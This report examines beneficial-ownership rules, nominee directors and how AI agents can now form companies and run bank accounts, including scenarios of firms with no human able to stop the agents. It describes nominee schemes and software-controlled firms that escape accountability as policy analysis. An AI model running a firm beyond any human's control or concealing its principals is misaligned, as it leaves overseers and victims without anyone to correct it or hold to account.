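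The first penalties were small. In September 2026 a London court convicted three directors in the first cases about acting without identity verification, and fined them between £80 and £307. The largest fine went to Marc Dillon, who had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague continue as a director. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* (2026) explains that he had a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent this. In another 131 convictions, for failing to file annual confirmation statements, the fines averaged £250. Fines this small may prompt a forgetful director to comply, but they would hardly deter someone who launders millions through a company. Refusing filings may matter more, because a company cannot be formed or file its confirmation statement until all its directors have verified their identities.

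Companies can serve as directors or appear on the register as controllers, but Mondaq's *Company Law* (2026) reports that the government will extend identity verification to them only "at a later date". People who file documents on a company's behalf will not have to verify their identity until at least November 2027. However, British law requires every company to have at least one human director, so a company that complies now has at least one verified human on record.

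That is a real improvement on a register to which a cabinet minister could be added without his consent. But Companies House (2025) warns in its guidance that impersonation has become much more difficult "but not impossible". A nominee can also verify her own identity honestly, because nobody has to show that a verified director or PSC controls the company. Once verified, she seldom needs to repeat the check and can use the same personal code for every role she takes on.

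### Europe's registries after the court ruling

An EU directive of 2015 required member states to set up ownership registries, and a 2018 amendment required them to open the entries on companies to the general public. A Luxembourg company and a person listed in that country's registry challenged public access, and the EU's Court of Justice struck down the 2018 requirement on 22 November 2022, in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*.

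The Court accepted that fighting money laundering can justify serious interference with privacy. But it held that letting anyone see who owns a company, and how large their interest is, went further than strictly necessary. The entries could reach an unlimited number of people, who could keep and spread them. The European Commission had argued that it was hard to define who has a legitimate interest in the information. The Court replied that this difficulty could not justify giving everyone access, and added that journalists and civil society organisations working against money laundering do have such an interest.

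The ruling left the registries in place, and officials and gatekeepers kept their access. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed theirs to the public almost immediately. Other countries, including Latvia and Estonia, kept theirs open under national law. Closing a registry to the public shuts out people who might notice a false entry, which matters most where nobody else checks the entries. But a public entry can expose an owner to harassment or kidnapping, and most of the people listed have done nothing wrong.

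A 2024 directive, (EU) 2024/1640, sets common rules for access to ownership registries. Journalists, civil society organisations and academics whose work is connected with preventing money laundering qualify without proving a separate interest in each company. So do people who may do business with a company and want to prevent links to money laundering. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to adopt these provisions. They may still differ in how they handle requests, what they charge and whether they give the wider public access.

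The directive also requires registries to verify the information they hold, and lets them inspect a company's premises if they doubt who owns it. Member states have until July 2027 to introduce most of these powers. An inspector who can ask for contracts and question staff might identify a controller whom a passport scan could not reveal. The effect will depend on how often registries carry out inspections.

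### What happens when owners must disclose

The best evidence on how disclosure rules affect company formation comes from Scottish limited partnerships, which featured in several large money laundering scandals. They had to start naming their controllers in June 2017. Global Witness found that registrations in the last quarter of that year were 80% lower than at their peak in late 2015. This suggests that some customers had wanted secrecy. But the peak came well before the rule, and newspapers had been exposing the partnerships in the meantime, so we can't attribute the whole fall to the rule.

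Studies of American property disagree about the effect of making companies disclose their owners. In 2016 FinCEN began ordering title insurers in certain areas, starting with Manhattan and Miami, to identify the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. The insurers reported confidentially to FinCEN rather than to a public registry, but buyers faced a similar choice between disclosing and staying away. Because the orders covered only some places, researchers could compare purchases there with purchases elsewhere. Hundtofte and Rantala (2018), in *Anonymous Capital Flows and U.S. Housing Markets*, estimated that all-cash purchases by companies fell by about 70%. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, found little sign of any effect, so the 70% estimate is not a reliable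 measure of what disclosure does.

The same three researchers later studied Britain's separate register for foreign companies that own land, which opened in August 2022. *The End of Londongrad?* (2023) reported that companies based in tax havens bought less property after the reform. Parliament passed the law within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, alongside heavy sanctions, so the effect of disclosure is hard to separate from that of the war.

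When purchases or registrations fall, owners may have given up, bought in their own names, used nominees, or moved to a country or type of entity with weaker rules. None of these studies follows hidden owners from one arrangement to the next, so they cannot show how many owners the registries reveal and how many they push into other arrangements. The repeat of the shell-company experiment found no evidence that a decade of new disclosure rules made providers stricter.

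In *Catch Me If You Can*, Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023) looked for the owners of about 152,000 properties on the British land register that were held through overseas shell companies. For 71% of the properties, essential information about the owners was missing or not public. Much of this was lawful, because the rules let a company report a trustee as its beneficial owner and kept the details of the people behind the trust off the public register.

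## Can a stand-in satisfy the check?

A nominee director, like the retired schoolteacher, can honestly pass an identity check while someone else runs the company. In the bank experiment, about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that they had to be the owner's. A company can get past even a bank that asks for the owner's documents by naming the nominee as the owner.

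### Why lawful companies use nominees

Nielson and Sharman (2022), in *Signatures for Sale*, a study for the World Bank and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, conclude that most nominee arrangements are probably legal and harmless. For example, a large investor may appoint a director to look after its interests on a company's board. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development does this to improve how the companies it invests in are run. Some countries require a locally resident director, so a foreign owner has to find one, as the researchers did when they formed companies in Australia and New Zealand.

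The director of a company that only holds a patent or a building has almost nothing to do, so one person can reasonably serve many such companies. Nominee shareholders also have ordinary uses. Stockbrokers hold clients' shares in their own names to settle trades faster, and some politicians put their assets under someone else's management while in office.

The development bank's nominee is supposed to know the business and argue at board meetings. At the other extreme, a nominee sells her signature and knows nothing about the company. Company law often doesn't distinguish between them, since both are directors.

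### What a nominee owes, and to whom

A nominee director has usually promised to follow the instructions of the principal, the person she stands in for, and a power of attorney often hands the running of the company back to the principal. But she owes the company the same duties as any other director. In New Zealand these include acting in good faith and in what she believes to be the company's best interests, and taking due care. A private agreement cannot remove these duties. British law recognises a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow, so a principal can acquire legal duties without holding any post.

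A nominee has more power than she normally uses. One lawyer told the researchers about serving as nominee director for a company whose owner had a mental breakdown and began giving instructions that would have damaged it. The lawyer ignored them until the owner recovered. Nominees who held money in Switzerland for Ferdinand Marcos, the former dictator of the Philippines, apparently took control of much of it after his death. Owners who hide behind nominees give up some control in exchange for secrecy, and private agreements restore only part of that control.

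### People who sign for thousands of companies

Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian provider, paid Leticia Montoya $6,000 a year. It charged clients $150 a year for a nominee director, a post she held in tens of thousands of companies. Six years after the Panama Papers leak, an online company database still listed her as an active officer of more than 16,000. A Canadian nominee received $100 for each of 200 directorships, including some at companies involved in crimes worth over $100 million. She testified in a New York case that she had only signed papers.

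The British company Savaro Limited shows how a stand-in can get past an ownership registry. Savaro was the intermediary in the purchase of the ammonium nitrate that exploded in the port of Beirut in August 2020, killing more than 200 people. Britain's register listed its owner as Marina Psyllou, who worked for an incorporation provider in Cyprus and was an officer of at least 159 companies. She told journalists that she was acting for someone else. Entering herself as the owner broke British law, but the identity verification that Britain has since introduced would not have revealed that she was a stand-in, because she gave her real identity.

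Some incorporation providers sell this service for bank checks as well. One answered an email demanding secrecy by offering a "nominee beneficial owner" who would pose as the owner to the bank. It quoted about $2,800 plus 0.5% of the money passing through the account. The bank would have had the wrong person on record. The provider still wanted the real owner's identity documents, though, so an investigator could have found him through its files.

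### How often providers suggested a nominee

Nielson and Sharman searched the replies to 20,079 emails for terms such as "nominee director", "resident director" and "local shareholder". They found such a term in 473 replies, although none of the emails had asked for a nominee. They reported this as 14% of 3,373 active replies, meaning replies from firms that did not refuse the customer. But 75 of the 473 were refusals, which the 3,373 exclude. Without those refusals, the figure is 398 out of 3,373, or 12%.

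| | Asked for the owner's photo identification or a visit | Did not ask | Refused the customer | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,919 | 1,454 | 2,871 | 6,244 |
| Mentioned a nominee, or a local or resident director or shareholder | 287 | 111 | 75 | 473 |
| Share that mentioned one | 15% | 8% | 3% | 8% |

Even 12% probably overstates how often providers offered to hide an owner, because the search also caught replies explaining that the law required a local director. Australia has such a law, and 20 of the 28 active replies from Australian providers used one of the search terms. Among replies to low-risk customers that used any of these terms, about seven in ten used the word "nominee" itself.

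The emails come from the second round of shell-company requests and from the more numerous requests for bank accounts that the same team sent to providers for *Banking bad*. The 14% therefore mostly describes replies to people who wanted bank accounts, and it does not independently confirm the earlier results. Findley and colleagues seem to have classified some replies differently in an earlier count of the same pool, since that count has fewer emails but more replies that asked for the owner's identification.

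Of the 398 providers that mentioned a nominee and were willing to do business, 72% wanted the owner's identification, compared with 55% of those that did not mention one. The providers that mentioned a nominee were offering to keep the owner's name off public records while holding it in their own files. An investigator who knew which provider to ask could still get the name with a court order.

Providers did not mention nominees or local directors more often to suspicious customers. They did so in response to 1.8% of emails that demanded secrecy, compared with 2.0% of ordinary ones. For emails using names that closely resembled those on an American sanctions list, the rate was 1.2%, or about six replies to 486 emails, which is too few to show a real difference. It looks as if providers that sell nominees describe them to everyone, as part of a standard price list.

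Mentions of nominees were more common in countries that required companies to register their beneficial owners (3.2% of emails, compared with 1.8% elsewhere). Registries may create demand for nominees by making ownership easier to look up. But countries with many nominees may have been quicker to set up registries, or a large financial industry may lead to both nominees and registries. Nielson and Sharman rightly treat the difference as a correlation.

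### Disclosure, licensing and bans

In March 2022 FATF (2022) announced "more robust transparency requirements for nominee arrangements" as part of its revision of Recommendation 24. Countries had previously been free to rely on unspecified other mechanisms. They must now use at least one of three approaches:

- Nominees disclose their status and identify their nominator, the person or company whose instructions they follow, and the public can see that they are nominees.
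- Professional nominees need a licence, and the authority responsible for ownership information receives the nominator's identity.
- The country bans nominees and enforces the ban.

The FSRC, the financial regulator in St Kitts, says that the disclosure duty covers both formal and informal arrangements, and that countries can rely on existing licences for regulated professions instead of creating a special one for nominees. Under FATF's new definitions, a nominee director is never the beneficial owner, so a gatekeeper that discovers one has to keep looking for the owner. Tax Justice Network argued in *Strong on risks, loose on solutions* (2022) that countries should also register the nominator's own beneficial owners. That would close a gap, since a nominator can be another company.

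Like ownership registries, the disclosure rule depends on people admitting what they are paid to conceal. A registrar could easily pick out someone with 159 posts, but not a cousin who signs for one company as a favour. Under licensing, professionals would risk losing their licences, but it does nothing about the cousin unless somebody reports her.

The researchers sent their emails before the 2022 revision, so the replies cannot show whether it works. The best evidence on licensing concerns providers rather than individual nominees. Jersey Finance's *Solving the Beneficial Ownership Conundrum* says that the island's regulated providers and registry have collected owners' details for almost 30 years. Jersey's providers had a perfect record in the first audit study, but they still sell nominees. They sent 16 active replies to the later emails and mentioned nominees or local directors five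 times, while American providers sent 159 and mentioned them seven times. Perhaps Americans need nominees less because their providers seldom ask for a passport. Licensing does not seem to have made stand-ins rare in Jersey, but it should make it more likely that someone knows whom they stand in for.

### Making directors answer for the company

New Zealand provides the strongest evidence that liability can work. In December 2009 Thai authorities stopped a plane, leased by a New Zealand company, that was carrying explosives and rocket-propelled grenades from North Korea to Iran. The company's only director was a recent immigrant who worked part-time for GT Group, an incorporation provider that paid her $15 per signature. She knew nothing about the weapons. A court convicted her on 74 counts of making false statements on registration forms but imposed no penalty. Nobody at GT Group was charged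 with hiding the people behind the shipment.

In 2014 New Zealand began requiring every company to have a human director living in the country, with limited exceptions for Australian residents. It also brought incorporation providers under its anti-money-laundering rules and set up a 17-member team to check them and investigate misuse. When Nielson and Sharman's team formed a company there in 2018, local providers refused to supply a nominee director because of the liability. The researchers think the use of New Zealand companies in international crime fell significantly, though they give no count. The changes affected fewer than 1% of the country's 550,000 companies, but they burdened honest foreigners with no local connection.

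The government changed several things at once, so inspection may have contributed as much as liability to any fall, and some criminals may have gone elsewhere. But the refusals are good evidence that a professional who expects to be held responsible for a company will not lend it a name for a small fee.

Britain also holds nominee directors fully liable, but with much less effect. Its authorities have rarely acted against them, and many live abroad, where British courts struggle to reach them. One nominee in Panama, whose British company was connected with a corruption scandal in Kyrgyzstan, told the campaign group Global Witness that acting "ONLY" as a nominee meant having no access to the company's operations or bank account. This was no defence in law, but the nominee was unlikely to be taken to court in Britain.

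Some countries also limit how many directorships a person may hold. India's Companies Act 2013 generally allows 20 and Ireland's Companies Act 2014 allows 25, with exceptions. Nielson and Sharman do not examine such caps, but Montoya's salary suggests their likely effect. Spread over 16,000 companies, $6,000 a year comes to about 38 cents each. With a limit of 25, the same salary would cost $240 per company, more than the $150 that Mossack Fonseca charged. That would end the mass-market version, but a customer moving millions would readily pay it, and a provider could recruit people who wanted only a little extra income. A cap is also hard to enforce across borders, because no single registrar sees all of a person's directorships.

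### A hidden principal, or none

All of these rules assume that a nominee stands in for someone. If she does, investigators can question her, offer her leniency in return for a name, or search the provider's files. In the Beirut case, Psyllou admitted there was another owner, and reporters from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project later traced the chemicals to Ukraine. The search often fails. One Panamanian firm promises clients that its directors will never know the clients' identities, so questioning a director would be useless. But someone still gave the instructions, and an investigator with more time or better records might find that person.

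Suppose instead that a nominee takes her instructions from AI agents. The investigator would want to know who set the agents up, who pays for the computers they run on and who receives the profits. If one of those people can still redirect the agents or shut the firm down, that person is an ordinary hidden principal, with software between them and the nominee. If the person who set the agents up has died or given up access, and the others only pay bills or collect money, there may be nobody behind the agents who can direct the firm. The investigator might then be able to explain every decision the firm made from the agents' records and still not find anyone who could be put on trial.

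Existing definitions don't fit a director who takes orders only from AI agents. FATF defines a nominator as an individual, a group of individuals or a legal person, and a British shadow director has to be a person. Software is none of these, so the director could truthfully declare that she had no nominator, and under FATF's definition she would not be a nominee. If the agents gave their orders through a second company, that company would count as the nominator, and the investigator would have to ask who controlled it. Again, there may be nobody. Nielson and Sharman describe companies that own each other in a circle, with no human owner. When a gatekeeper finds no owner, FATF's fallback is to name a senior manager, who could be the same director, and the entry would be accurate.

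The law can then either treat her as the director she claims to be or accept that the trail ends with her. She already has a director's legal powers, and there may be no human principal to dismiss her for using them. Whether she can use them in practice depends on whether she can see the instructions, recognize harmful ones and refuse them, as the lawyer who overruled his client did. Montoya could not have done that for 16,000 companies. Nor could a director without access to the bank account, if the agents could make payments without her.

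Liability would give a director a reason to insist on that access before she signed. New Zealand's experience suggests that many professionals would turn the job down and that those who accepted would want far more than $150 a year. An AI-run firm could still look for someone with little to lose, like the part-time worker who signed for $15. A court could convict that person too, but the agents would go on trading until someone froze the account or closed the company.

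## Can an AI-run firm get a company and a bank account today?

An AI agent can now do most of the work of forming an American company and opening its bank account. A human still has to pass the identity check, and the American bank rule requires an ordinary company to name at least one human when it opens an account. After that, the agent can run the account, and the person who passed the check may never have to do anything again.

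### What Meow automates

Meow, an American financial technology company, offers one of the most complete services of this kind. Partner banks such as Cross River Bank and Grasshopper Bank hold its customers' deposits because Meow is not a bank. *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026) announced the banking service in April. On 28 May, Meow's chief executive, Brandon Arvanaghi, announced in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (2026) that an agent could also form the company.

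*Form Your LLC in Claude* (Crawford, 2026) describes one run, from start to finish, of using Anthropic's AI model Claude to set up a limited liability company (LLC) in Delaware. An LLC is a flexible American type of company whose owners are called members. The table adds details from *Business Banking Account for an LLC* (Arvanaghi, 2026), a step-by-step guide published in June.

| Step | Who does it, according to Meow |
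|---|---|
| Choose the company's type, state and name | Human, answering the agent's questions |
| Say who the beneficial owner is | Human |
| Sign up with Meow and confirm the email address | Agent, which has access to the inbox |
| Prove the beneficial owner's identity | Human, on a phone |
| File the formation papers with the state | Agent |
| Apply for a federal tax number | Agent |
| Fill in and submit the bank application | Agent, using the human's answers about where the money comes from |
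| Review the application | Partner bank |
| Make payments | Agent prepares them and a human approves them, unless the customer opts out of approvals |

The identity check runs through Plaid, a financial data company. According to *Founder Identity Verification* (Crawford, 2026), the owner photographs a passport or driving licence, takes a selfie, and gives a Social Security number and home address. Founders from abroad often need only a passport and an address. Plaid keeps the documents from the AI model, and the agent receives only a pass or fail result.

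American law lets a bank accept a photocopy of an owner's passport from someone else. This selfie check goes further because the owner normally has to take part, but it doesn't test whether she controls the company.

The owner may also have to verify her identity only once. Crawford writes that Meow reuses a verified profile for the same person's later companies without asking for her documents again, but another Meow post, *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, describes a fresh Plaid check for each company. If Crawford is right, an agent with access to a verified profile could set up a second company with little or no further effort from the owner.

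Meow's description of who approves payments has also changed. In April, Crawford wrote that no money would move without approval. By June, Arvanaghi was describing a "full autonomy" setting, for customers who accept the risk, in which the agent pays without asking anyone. EMARKETER's *AI agents could make opening—and switching—bank accounts easier* calls the product an AI layer on top of business banking rather than a fully autonomous service. That fits the default settings, but an AI-run firm would choose the full-autonomy setting.

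All of this information comes from Meow. EMARKETER and the Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* rely on the company's announcements rather than their own tests. Crawford's example was also an easy case, with a single owner and an ordinary business. Crawford says unusual ownership can lead the partner bank to review an application more closely.

### Who is liable for the agent's actions

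Under Meow's *Terms of Service* (2026), the customer must be a legal entity and must supply whatever Meow or its banks need to verify the company, anyone who owns 25% or more of it, and a control person. These requirements match the American bank rule. The customer also accepts full responsibility for every transaction through its account. Meow's *Developer API Addendum* (2025) makes the customer responsible for everything done with its access keys, the credentials an agent uses.

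Cross River Bank's *Business Deposit Account Agreement* lets the bank treat any instruction sent with the customer's verified credentials as authorised, no matter who sent it or how. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the company therefore normally bears the loss. Meow limits most claims against itself to the greater of $100 and the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Since Meow advertises accounts without fees, the limit for many customers would be $100.

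The customer in these contracts is the company, not the owner who took the selfie. The identity check makes the owner easy to find, but if an agent runs up debts that the company cannot pay, creditors usually cannot collect from her. A court can still hold her liable for her own fraud or other wrongdoing. Meow promotes this separation of owner and company as a reason to give each agent its own LLC.

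The terms also seem to assume human users. Anyone acting for the customer must be at least 18, and customers may share their credentials only with authorised individuals. Another clause bans access through software agents that Meow does not provide. Meow could hardly enforce these clauses strictly against customers it invited to connect Claude. The company seems to have launched the product without fully rewriting its contract.

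### ANNA and other services

ANNA Money, a British provider of business accounts, says it ran a similar test in which an AI agent used its ordinary website as a human customer would (FF News, *ANNA Money Becomes First UK Financial Institution to Prove LLM/Agent Capability*, 2025). According to the announcement, the agent filled in the forms, logged in, completed the identity checks, paid, and submitted the application to Companies House. By the end it had a business account and a virtual card.

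ANNA did not say whose identity the agent used. If an employee supplied her own documents, the test shows that an agent can fill in forms, which is useful but unsurprising. If the agent passed without a real person behind it, the checks failed. The test took place before Britain made identity verification compulsory for new directors, so anyone repeating it today would need a verified person.

Several American services offer parts of the same process. doola lets agents guide a customer through forming an LLC, up to the filing in Wyoming. Naïve sends doola the stored identity details of a person it has already verified. A doola press release describes Ramp for Agents, which forms a company and applies for a business account from one prompt but leaves "every critical approval" to the entrepreneur.

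ClawBank makes the boldest claim, that its agent Manfred formed its own company. According to Unchained, CoinDesk reported in May that Manfred had obtained a tax number, a federally insured bank account and a crypto wallet. In Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*, the developer, Justice Conder, says that to the company's knowledge no AI agent had done this before. The blog Rentier Digital says that Conder signed as the company's legal guarantor. The blog is a weak source, but a human guarantor would explain how Manfred got an account. If the blog is right, Manfred did the paperwork for a company with a human behind it, much as the agents of Meow's customers do.

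### Three AI-run firms apply for an account

Suppose three AI-run firms apply truthfully for American bank accounts. A founder owns the first outright, a holding company or trust owns the second, and no human owns the third.

| | Founder owns it | Company or trust owns it | No human owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of 25% or more | The founder | Any human whose indirect stake reaches 25%, or the trustee | None |
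| Person in control | The founder, as managing member | A human whom the firm has appointed to a senior post | The same, if there is one |
| Who signs the form | The founder | A human authorised to open the account | The same, if there is one |
| Is there an accountable human? | Yes, if she can still stop the agents | Only if someone named can stop them | Only if the appointee can stop them |

The founder can honestly name herself as both owner and person in control, even if she has never instructed the agents. The American rule counts a managing member as a person in control, and she has the legal power to replace the agents. To be fully candid, she would also disclose that AI agents make all the decisions, but the rule does not require the bank to ask. A bank might still find out by asking how the business works.

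The customer is an accountable human only if she can use her power over the agent. Arvanaghi says that a customer can revoke an agent's key from Meow's dashboard and cut off its access immediately. But the agent controls the email address used to verify the account. If the customer has lost her own login, she may have to prove her identity to Meow or the bank before she can stop the agent. Closing the account would also not recover money the agent had already moved out.

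Meow recommends that the founder's holding company own a separate LLC for each agent. If one founder owns the whole holding company, the bank traces ownership through it to her, and she indirectly owns 100% of each LLC. If ten investors each own 10% of the holding company, none of them reaches the threshold for being listed as an owner, so the form lists only a person in control.

Under the American rule, that person can be a senior officer or anyone else who regularly performs similar functions. In an AI-run firm, no human regularly performs them, so the firm has to appoint someone to a senior post before it can fill in the form truthfully. An officer of the holding company who could dismiss the agents would be a much better choice than a bookkeeper with a new title, but the bank might not be able to tell the difference.

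If a trust owns the firm, the American form lists the trustee as the owner. FATF's standard is broader and includes the person who set up the trust, the trustees, the beneficiaries and anyone else with ultimate control. A trustee can be a good accountable human because she holds the shares and has legal duties in how she uses them, but the trust's terms can limit her role. Since 2004, the British Virgin Islands has had a type of trust designed to keep trustees out of running the companies they hold.

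The firm with no human owner can truthfully leave the ownership part of the American form blank, just as a company with five 20% owners can, but it must name a person in the control part. If it appoints a human manager, it can name her there, and a European gatekeeper would record that it found no owner and identify her as a senior manager. If the firm has no human manager either, an honest application fails because the bank cannot complete its checks and nobody can sign the form.

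It would face an obstacle earlier at Meow, whose tool won't form a company without the result of a beneficial owner's identity check, according to Meow's technical guide. The American tax authority also asks for an individual's name as the "responsible party" when a company applies for a tax number. But a founder might pass every check, open the account and then give up her membership, leaving the company without an owner. American banks no longer have to repeat the ownership check for each new account, so the bank might not find out unless the firm told it or something looked suspicious.

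### Can a company exist without human members?

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued, in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, that software could control an LLC that has no members. One person forms the LLC as its only member. She adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC, which commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides. She then gives up her membership. Bayern argued that the company could survive this, but her departure might end it, depending on how a court read the law.

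The main obstacle is a rule in the uniform LLC law, a model that many states have adopted. The rule dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern read it as a default that the operating agreement could override. In later work he also considered two LLCs that own each other, so that each always has a member without any human being one.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, disagreed in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), arguing that these laws, read as a whole, assume that a company has members. Courts seem more likely to agree with him, because the 90-day rule seems meant to give a company time to find a new member. But this is uncertain, because the legislators who wrote these laws were not thinking about software, and state laws differ. His objection is also weaker when two companies own each other, since each has a member.

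Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took Bayern's argument as a warning. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argued that companies controlled by software would do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to punish is an advantage. He also argued that governments would struggle to stop them because governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, companies can easily move to another jurisdiction, and states compete for registration fees.

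His first reason has become stronger in the United States, where the federal ownership registry no longer covers domestic companies. The other two matter less to a firm that needs a bank account. Moving from Delaware to Wyoming changes which company law applies, but the federal bank rule is the same in both states. His account of crime is also a forecast, and criminals might prefer software they can still control.

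The argument has since moved into politics. John Nay, founder of the legal AI company Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 article in *Science* making a case similar to Bayern's. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, summarise that article as saying that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. Government Technology reported that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, had earlier told a state commission that an AI probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. Both statements could be right, since a human can start a company and then leave an AI agent to run it.

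### Delaware's proposed AI company

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez want Delaware to create a new type of company managed by an AI agent, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). An AIC could own property, make contracts and go to court. They argue that AI agents will do business anyway, and that without a legal form in the United States this activity will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a late-November review by the law firm Fasken, reports that the bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027.

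At first AICs would operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial lasting 30 months. In the June draft, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a committee that includes the Secretary of State and the Attorney General decides who may take part. Applicants must:

- name an individual as their point of contact
- disclose any criminal convictions of their key personnel
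- prove that they and the AIC have enough capital
- swear that they can terminate the AI agent if officials suspend the trial

The last requirement comes closer to an accountable human than anything on an American bank form, because it concerns the power to stop the agent. However, the draft requires only the applicant company, not its point of contact, to have that power. Summaries of the plan say an AIC's single member can be a person or an entity, but the draft's application rules require the applicant to be a Delaware entity. Every AIC in the trial would therefore be owned by another company, and finding its human owners would mean tracing the chain of ownership upwards.

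The member would not owe the AIC's debts unless the member had left the AIC short of capital or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* quotes David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, who worries about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the state is trying to define who is liable. Jenkins (2026) notes that Ann Lipton, another law professor, doubts whether the AIC would shield its owners from liability as intended. In TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*, Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, predicts an overly generous liability shield that nobody has properly justified.

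An AIC's liability shield is less new than some critics imply, because ordinary LLCs already protect their owners from most of the company's debts. The new elements are official approval for a company with no human manager and duties that an LLC does not have, such as logging its activities and telling customers that it is an autonomous test entity. These duties might make an AIC easier to hold to account than the AI-run LLCs that people can set up now, but a founder who wants less scrutiny could choose the LLC.

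Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the plan, so he is not neutral about it. WHYY reports that Delaware declined to say whether it was paying Norm Ai. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports that James Comer, who chairs the committee, has demanded documents. He fears that the plan would protect powerful AI companies from responsibility for reckless harm.

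The draft bars AICs from the business of banking, but an AIC would still need a bank account to be paid in the ordinary way. State law would let the AIC operate without a human in control, but Delaware cannot waive the federal bank rule, so the AIC would have to name one. Its member could meet this requirement by giving one of the member's own officers a senior post in the AIC.

### States that deny AI legal personhood

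Other states are moving in the opposite direction. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine state legislatures that had introduced or enacted laws denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had enacted such laws by 2024. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, and in June bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri.

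A ban on AI personhood does little to stop an AI-run firm, because the company is already a legal person. The company can own money and sign contracts while an AI agent makes the decisions as its software or tool. A ban would matter more if someone tried to make an AI system itself a member or shareholder.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes further. LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025) reports that the bill would also make it illegal to appoint an AI system to a management role in a company. A founder could probably still name herself as manager and follow an agent's advice every time, which would look to a bank the same as managing the firm herself.

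The bill had not left its House committee by March 2026, according to the Ohio General Assembly's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, and it will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the session ends in December. Alexander and Simon (2025) agree in *Ohio’s AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* that AI systems are not people, but they consider the bill too broad. Even if Ohio passes it, a founder could form the company in another state, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its management.

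### Identifying the agent

Another approach is to identify the agent as well as the company. In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'* (December 2025), Gorelov proposes that banks verify each agent's origin and owner, record what the customer has allowed it to do, and monitor its behaviour. He suggests that money laundering rules might already require banks to link every agent to a verified customer. Gorelov works for the Klaros Group, a consultancy, so he may benefit if banks take on new compliance work.

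Alan Chan and colleagues suggested in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running copy of an AI system should carry an identifier, with information attached for the people who deal with that copy. In 2025, the card networks Visa and Mastercard introduced schemes to help merchants recognise approved shopping agents. These schemes are mainly concerned with fraud, since a shop wants to know that a real cardholder sent the agent.

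Meow already uses a simple form of agent ID. Each agent gets its own key with its own limits, and the account's log records its actions. An investigator could see which agent made a payment and which company it worked for, but would still need the company's ownership records to find an accountable human. An agent ID would help more if it had to name someone who could switch the agent off, and if somebody tested whether that person could do so.

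An ID would also leave some liability disputes open. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight exactly as instructed but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The traveller can still argue that she never authorised a connection she could not make, even though everyone knows whose agent booked it.

No regulator appears to require banks to use an ID scheme for AI agents. FATF's Recommendations and the American bank rule cover identifying people and companies, and neither requires an ID for an agent.

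### Getting paid without a bank

An AI-run firm might avoid banks by using stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money at a fixed rate, usually one dollar each. Spending them requires a secret key, which is stored in a wallet. An exchange or other business can hold the key for a customer, or the owner can hold it herself. Software can create a self-held wallet just by generating a key, so an AI agent can make one without giving anyone a name.

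Under FATF's standards, crypto exchanges and firms that hold wallets for customers are supposed to identify their customers and the beneficial owners of any that are companies. The new EU regulation also treats crypto businesses as gatekeepers. In the United States, exchanges generally count as money transmitters and must verify their customers. The rule requiring banks to identify a company's 25% owners and persons in control does not cover exchanges, though many ask about owners anyway.

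The customers of stablecoin issuers are mainly exchanges and other large firms that buy tokens from the issuers and redeem them for cash. The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, requires American stablecoin issuers to verify the identity of their account holders. The act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. In the EU, issuers of stablecoins tied to a single currency must be banks or licensed electronic money institutions, both of which are gatekeepers.

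Someone who receives a stablecoin in a self-held wallet is usually not the issuer's customer. If she then pays another self-held wallet, no exchange handles the payment and nobody has a duty to identify either side. Some checks apply when the money reaches a gatekeeper. For example, when a customer of an EU crypto business sends more than €1,000 to a self-held wallet, the business must assess whether the customer controls that wallet.

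Meow connects the two systems. Its customers can exchange stablecoins through its partner Bridge, and its agents can send them as payments. Meow has identified the customer, but the payment may go to a self-held wallet whose owner nobody has identified.

Agents already make some payments through x402, a payment protocol built for them, though the figures are uncertain. The Miami Herald relays a claim from DailyCoin that x402 had handled more than $600 million through nearly 500,000 active AI wallets by early 2026, an average of about $1,200 per wallet. One person can create many wallets, so the number of wallets is weak evidence of how many AI-run firms exist.

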